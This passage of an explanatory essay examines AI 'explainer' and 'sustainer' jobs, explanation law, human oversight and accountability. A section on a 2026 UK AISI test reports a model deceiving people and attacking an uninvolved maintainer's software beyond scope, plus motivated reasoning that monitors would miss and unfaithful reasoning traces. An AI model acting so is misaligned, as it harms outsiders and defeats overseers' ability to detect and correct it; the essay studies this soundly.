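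Scholars disagreed about what this required. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that companies owed people only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that people cannot contest a decision without knowing what produced it.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the dispute on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have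 changed the result. LIME, the tool chosen in the article, produces similar information, so it suits the law rather well. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Wilson and his co-authors were therefore right about the direction of the law, though it took eight years to become clear. They were wrong about "any decision," since the right covers only decisions with significant effects. The decision must also generally be fully automated, although the court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

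The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even where a person makes the final decision. Under Article 86, people can ask an organization to explain clearly what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the 2024 text, this right was to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's proposal for this delay did not change the date of Article 86 but postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system. The right will probably be hard to enforce until those provisions apply.

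### Where the 75,000 explainers came from

Wilson's figure of about 75,000 new explainer jobs under the GDPR probably comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. *GDPR's global reach demands at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide*, which the association published in November 2016, gives the same number, but as an estimate of data protection officers. The link is an inference from the matching number, law and timing.

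A data protection officer is not an explainer, and the job has more in common with a sustainer's. MarTech's *GDPR introduces a new job position* lists the officer's legal tasks, which include informing and advising the organization and its employees, monitoring compliance and dealing with the regulator. The list does not include explaining automated decisions to customers, and a town council must appoint an officer even if it uses no algorithms. The estimate also covered all the officers the law would require worldwide, whereas Wilson presented it as the number of jobs appearing in one year.

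The forecast of 75,000 data protection officers was, if anything, too low. Fennessy reported the association's follow-up research in *An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe*, as the law's first anniversary approached. The number of full-time jobs is smaller than the number of registrations, because one officer can serve several organizations and many have other duties. No comparable count of explainers exists, so the case for that role should not rely on the 75,000 figure.

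### Whether explanations improve decisions

By 2025 Wilson was making a different case for explainers, arguing that explanations improve the work of the people who receive them. He told Marr that factory workers made five times fewer errors identifying defective parts when they saw an explainable AI recommendation. He also said that doctors' accuracy rose by 10 points with explainable AI and fell by 20 with black-box systems.

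The factory figure matches *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products were defective. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heatmap of the image areas that led to it. The median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. The average gain was less dramatic, at about 8 percentage points of accuracy, and a second experiment with radiologists reading chest X-rays found a gain of about 5. These are good experiments, with preregistered designs and people doing their real jobs. But Wilson's summary omits that they compare AI with explanations to AI without them, so the fivefold drop in errors does not measure how much better workers do than when they inspect products without AI. Software drew the heatmaps, so the result supports giving workers explanations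 but does not show that anyone needs to hire an explainer.

Marr cites no study for the doctors' figures, and they are hard to reconcile with a large experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. An accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Black-box advice therefore helped when it was right. Wrong advice caused the large losses, and explanations did little to prevent them.

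Studies suggest that language models pose a greater danger because they can write a fluent explanation for any answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a model's help, and found that explanations made them rely more on its answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

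The most likely reason for the difference is that people can check some explanations but not others. An inspector can look at the spot on a circuit board that a heatmap highlights, while someone reading a persuasive paragraph on an unfamiliar subject has nothing to test. If that is right, a good explainer should supply evidence that the listener can verify, and a company should judge explainers by how often people catch the system's mistakes, not by how much people trust the system.

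### An autopsy in 2026

The article's forensics analyst examined a single score. By 2026 investigators also had to explain the behavior of AI agents over long tasks. One public example is a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used deception to try to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

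Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character and part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investigators tested whether this belief had caused the attack. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was live. They then let the model continue, with software simulating the outside world. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was within the scope of the task.

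Like LIME, this method involves changing the input and watching the output. The results contradicted the obvious explanation, that a false belief about the maintainer was the main cause of the attacks. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. If the false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have stopped the attacks well before the 16th addition. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%, but a safe system's rate should be close to zero.

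Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is more likely, meaning that the model's reasoning favored whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. In one, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. The investigators suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

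They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also noted more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the investigators could not tell whether the models had improved or recognized the test.

The investigation is a good example of the forensics analyst's job, and it shows how demanding the job has become. Six researchers worked on it under terms agreed with Anthropic, with access to unredacted records and the models' full written reasoning. A company that rents a model from a developer would rarely get such access. The work was also not "uniquely human," because another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, ran the 100 scenarios. Finding the cause also doesn't settle who should answer for the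 conduct.

### A model's own explanation

A model's written reasoning looks like the explanation that LIME could only approximate, because the model produces it on the way to its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without this reasoning. They also warn that it is unclear how to verify reasoning that comes from the system under investigation.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested this directly by slipping hints into test questions and selecting the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the UK results show that the problem persists in a different form. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs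 in which it attacked contained any reasoning about harm to real people.

An explainer can therefore draw hypotheses from the system's written reasoning, then test them by changing the circumstances and running the system again. Taking the reasoning at face value is risky, even for automated monitors. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning made the behavior look justified.

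## Sustainers: people who keep AI systems safe, and who answers for them

An explainer who finds the cause of a failure has not yet prevented the next one. Daugherty and Wilson give that job to sustainers, and their 2018 book names five kinds:

- A **context designer** fits a new system to its task, its users and their workplace. When General Motors and Fanuc built a robot to work beside people, even the paint mattered. Orange suggested danger and yellow suggested caution, so the engineers chose a lime "safety green."
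- An **AI safety engineer** tries to anticipate unintended consequences and deals urgently with any harm.
- An **ethics compliance manager** acts as watchdog and ombudsman when a system violates accepted norms, for instance by discriminating.
- An **automation ethicist** evaluates noneconomic effects, such as employees' fear for their jobs or the revulsion people feel at robots that look almost human.
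- A **machine relations manager** reviews the performance of all the company's AI systems, extends the good ones to other departments and demotes or retires the bad ones.

To show the need for these jobs, the book cites the Accenture survey in which most companies lacked high confidence in their systems' fairness and safety. But the survey measured companies' beliefs about their systems rather than the systems' behavior. A company that had never tested for bias could be very confident, and one that hired a good ethics compliance manager might become less confident as the manager found problems.

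### A credit decision, from detection to repair

In the book, the ethics compliance manager investigates and fixes the credit-approval system that discriminates, perhaps with a forensics analyst's help, but Daugherty and Wilson don't describe the steps. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts and approves 600 from Northside and 420 from Southside. All the figures in this example are invented, except the average loan below. Southside's approval rate is 70% of Northside's. American regulators use 80% as a rough threshold for investigating hiring practices, and a lender could use the same threshold to decide when to investigate its loan approvals.

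The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because Southside's applicants may have lower incomes or larger debts. So the manager compares applicants with similar finances, then has the analyst remove suspect inputs and run the model again.

| Comparison | Gap in approval rates (invented) |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 18 points |
| Applicants with similar finances | 10 points |
| Similar finances, without the postal code | 6 points |
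| Similar finances, without the postal code or number of recent moves | 1 point |

Removing the postal code is not enough here because the number of moves is a partial proxy for it, perhaps because more people rent in Southside. This danger is realistic, since ZestFinance, a credit-scoring company that the book praises for explaining its decisions, lowered an applicant's "stability" score for moving a dozen times in a few years.

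Removing the two inputs to repair the model may make its predictions slightly worse. If that led to three more defaults per 1,000 loans, the lender would lose at most about $1,800 in principal, based on ZestFinance's average loan of $600. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that loss. Somebody also has to reconsider the applicants whom the old model refused and repeat the comparison every month in case the gap returns.

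The manager can run every test and still lack the authority to order the change. In the book's diagram of the role, sustainers work "with C-suite input" and may override a system for reasons of profitability, law or ethics. In this example those reasons conflict, and the book doesn't say which should come first.

### Moderators and safety drivers

The tens of thousands of people Facebook added after the Cambridge Analytica scandal are Daugherty's largest group of sustainers, but they fit the definition poorly. Many were content moderators, who judge posts one at a time. They don't check whether the ranking algorithm promotes harmful posts, and they cannot change or withdraw the algorithm. More moderators would not have prevented the scandal, which began with an app that collected users' data through Facebook's tools for outside developers.

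The work also made the new jobs look unappealing. An essay in Fortune (2023) describes "scrubbing Facebook posts" as typically traumatic and badly paid. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Daugherty had a commercial interest in this example, too. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Accenture was Facebook's largest moderation contractor, with contracts for moderation and other services worth at least $500 million a year.

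The "AI safety trainer" in a self-driving car, Wilson's example in the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, is a better fit because this person watches the system and can take over. A fatal crash shows how hard the job can be. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

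The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. The operator was a sustainer who could brake, but Uber had made the job harder by reducing the crew from two people to one and disabling the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

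### Oversight and accountability

The Tempe operator had a duty of oversight, which means monitoring a system with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Accountability means answering for the system's decisions and bearing the consequences. A company can have either without the other. For example, an executive may be accountable for a system that nobody monitors, and a diligent reviewer may have no say in whether the company keeps using it.

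A table in Daugherty and Wilson's book asks companies to identify which decisions they delegate to machines, which require a person, and "who is accountable in either case." Eastwood reported that in May 2018 Daugherty discussed an investigation of Uber for charging surge prices during a state of emergency in Massachusetts. Daugherty said an algorithm might recommend the higher price but could not answer for the decision. Mark Zuckerberg had testified before Congress about Facebook a month earlier, and Daugherty told executives that "it's going to be you in front of Congress."

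This was good advice, but none of the five jobs carries it out. Sustainers investigate, limit and repair, while the accountable person appears only in the table. For sustainers to make AI responsible, they must notice errors and have the power to act on them, and the people in control must be held accountable for what goes wrong.

### Whether overseers notice errors

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

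More recent research supports part of his criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias.

But the bias varies in strength. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it (one is listed twice) and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that tested experts this way. This favors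 Daugherty and Wilson's idea of a dedicated, trained sustainer over a rule that some employee must click "approve."

AI agents may remove much of that advantage, because they work faster than any expert can read. The management researcher Thomas Davenport, long an advocate of human review, said in June 2026 that the reviews he was seeing in companies were "very cursory" and that people were "being pestered to approve things rapidly," according to a transcript published by Shimabukuro. A person who must approve 200 actions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Davenport's examples came from his research and consulting, not a survey. A company could easily check its own reviewers by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

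### Whether they can act

Noticing a problem achieves little if the company can ignore the person who reports it. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 review of the research, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to responsible AI. The problem is older than AI. Ruster cites a study of Fortune 1000 companies in 1994, which found that most had adopted ethics codes, the inexpensive part of an ethics program, but that they differed widely in whether they put the codes into practice.

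Some of the evidence comes from a 2021 study by Bogdana Rakova, then at Accenture, and her colleagues, who interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI. The interviewees commonly described unclear accountability, incentives that worked against them, and employers who acted only under outside pressure. Interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk. Still, regulators required that the bank model validators described earlier be independent and have the authority to challenge a model, an advantage that many of the interviewees lacked.

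David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that finding problems after release and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures," and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

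Robinson's account is one former employee's judgment, and the published excerpts don't describe a launch that went ahead over his objection. But under OpenAI's published safety framework, an internal group advises on risks and the company's leaders decide, so a person can document the safety of 12 launches without having the power to stop any of them.

Wilson told Marr in 2025 that 98% of executives understood the importance of good risk management, but only about 2% of the companies Accenture had examined were practicing responsible AI "in a holistic and action-based way." He didn't define "holistic" in the interview, and a strict definition would produce a low figure. Even so, his estimate is much stronger evidence for the original claim that companies needed sustainers than for the claim that they would hire them.

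Allwork.Space (2026) reports growing demand for workers in model oversight, misuse prevention and compliance auditing. In a 2025 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 77% of respondents said their organizations were working on AI governance. These respondents are more likely than most people to work for organizations that take governance seriously, and "working on" it may mean adding a duty to a privacy officer's job. Neither source gives the number of sustainers.

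### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's 2019 paper draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, the public focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems that had confused them.

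The Tempe case followed a similar course. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some blame, since the operator's job was to watch the road. But Uber's managers had chosen the crew size, the braking settings and the level of supervision, and no court convicted any of them.

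Blame fell on the company instead after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car had no driver to prosecute. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company's chief executive resigned, and Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report about the accident. The two cases suggest that putting a person beside a machine can make it harder to hold the company accountable, though the comparison is imperfect because Cruise made its position worse by trying to mislead investigators.

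*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a useful test called tracing, which requires that a system's behavior be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager fails the test if the company names them as responsible but they can neither understand nor change the system. Many sustainers would fail it too, unless their employers gave them more authority than the job descriptions promise.

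### Managing machines like staff

In February 2026, *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026), published in Harvard Business Review, proposed a role very close to the machine relations manager, which once looked like the most fanciful of the five titles. An agent manager is responsible for how a company's AI agents learn, collaborate, perform and work safely with people. An extract from the article describes Zach Stauber, who runs a group of customer-support, sales and marketing agents on a Salesforce platform. He begins and ends each day with dashboards and scorecards, helps agents that are performing poorly and works with them on difficult cases.

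The proposal addresses the problem that responsibility for an agent's bad decision may be spread among the developer, the business unit, the IT department and the risk managers, as PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* explains. A named manager is better than four groups that can each blame another. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) went further in March and recommended treating agents more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluations, while people remain responsible for oversight and risk.

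An experiment by the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of an Accenture competitor, suggests that comparing AI to employees can do harm. According to a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, the study covered more than 1,200 managers, who identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

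The full design makes the result narrower than this summary suggests. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary working paper, reports that 1,261 human resources and finance managers took an initial survey and 813 formed the final sample for the experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same in every group.

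Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organizational charts. These managers made up 23% of the initial survey. If their share was the same in the experiment, it included about 190 of them, or roughly 60 per label. Their companies also differ from others in size and industry, but the researchers found that neither difference explained the pattern.

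The working paper gives the decline as 16%, not 18%, and measures it with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and R is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. Someone who finds four of ten errors and raises two false alarms has a P of 0.67, an R of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.5. For managers in companies with agents on the chart, F1 fell from 0.44 with the "tool" label to about 0.37 with the "employee" label. They were also more likely to ask for another review with the "employee" label (72%, up from 50%), even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

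The low scores under every label may matter more than the difference between labels. In the full sample, managers who thought they were checking a tool's work averaged only 0.48. They were experienced and were reviewing the kind of document they handle at work, so a company that relies on one quick review should expect to miss many errors, however it labels the author.

Wiles and colleagues call this shift in responsibility an "accountability wedge," because managers blame a system that no one can discipline. One manager told them that the company would not "penalize the AI" with a poor performance review or a lost bonus. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that employees at one company asked why "Kevin," their AI agent, had made a mistake. Outsiders may not shift blame to the AI in this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assign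 more responsibility to an employee who works with AI, even when this is unwarranted. A manager could therefore feel less responsible and check less carefully but still take most of the blame, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

The experiment tested only one part of managing agents, the label, so it doesn't refute Fuller's case for clear roles and regular evaluation. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. Daugherty and Wilson called for something similar in their 2018 table. The machine relations manager's tasks are sound, but talk of promoting and demoting systems encourages people to think of a system as a colleague who can take the blame.

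*The age of co-intelligence* (2026), a recent report by Accenture and the Wharton School, is clearer on this point. It says that people must be "in the lead," setting limits and "owning outcomes," not merely "in the loop." Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'* that the report also suggests companies may need a "chief agentic resources officer." A senior executive would have the authority that most sustainers lack. But one executive cannot inspect thousands of agents' decisions, so the post would improve accountability more than oversight.

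### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act turns part of the sustainer's job into a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

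The May 2026 postponement covers both articles. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority addresses the weakness that Rakova's interviewees described, since an overseer whom managers can ignore would not satisfy it. The duties fall on the organization, not on the employee who reviews the output. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This makes it harder to use the reviewer as a crumple zone, at least with regulators, though an employer can still dismiss the reviewer. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a lender could give a trained person full authority to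 reject the system's decisions and still not know whether that person notices the bad ones.
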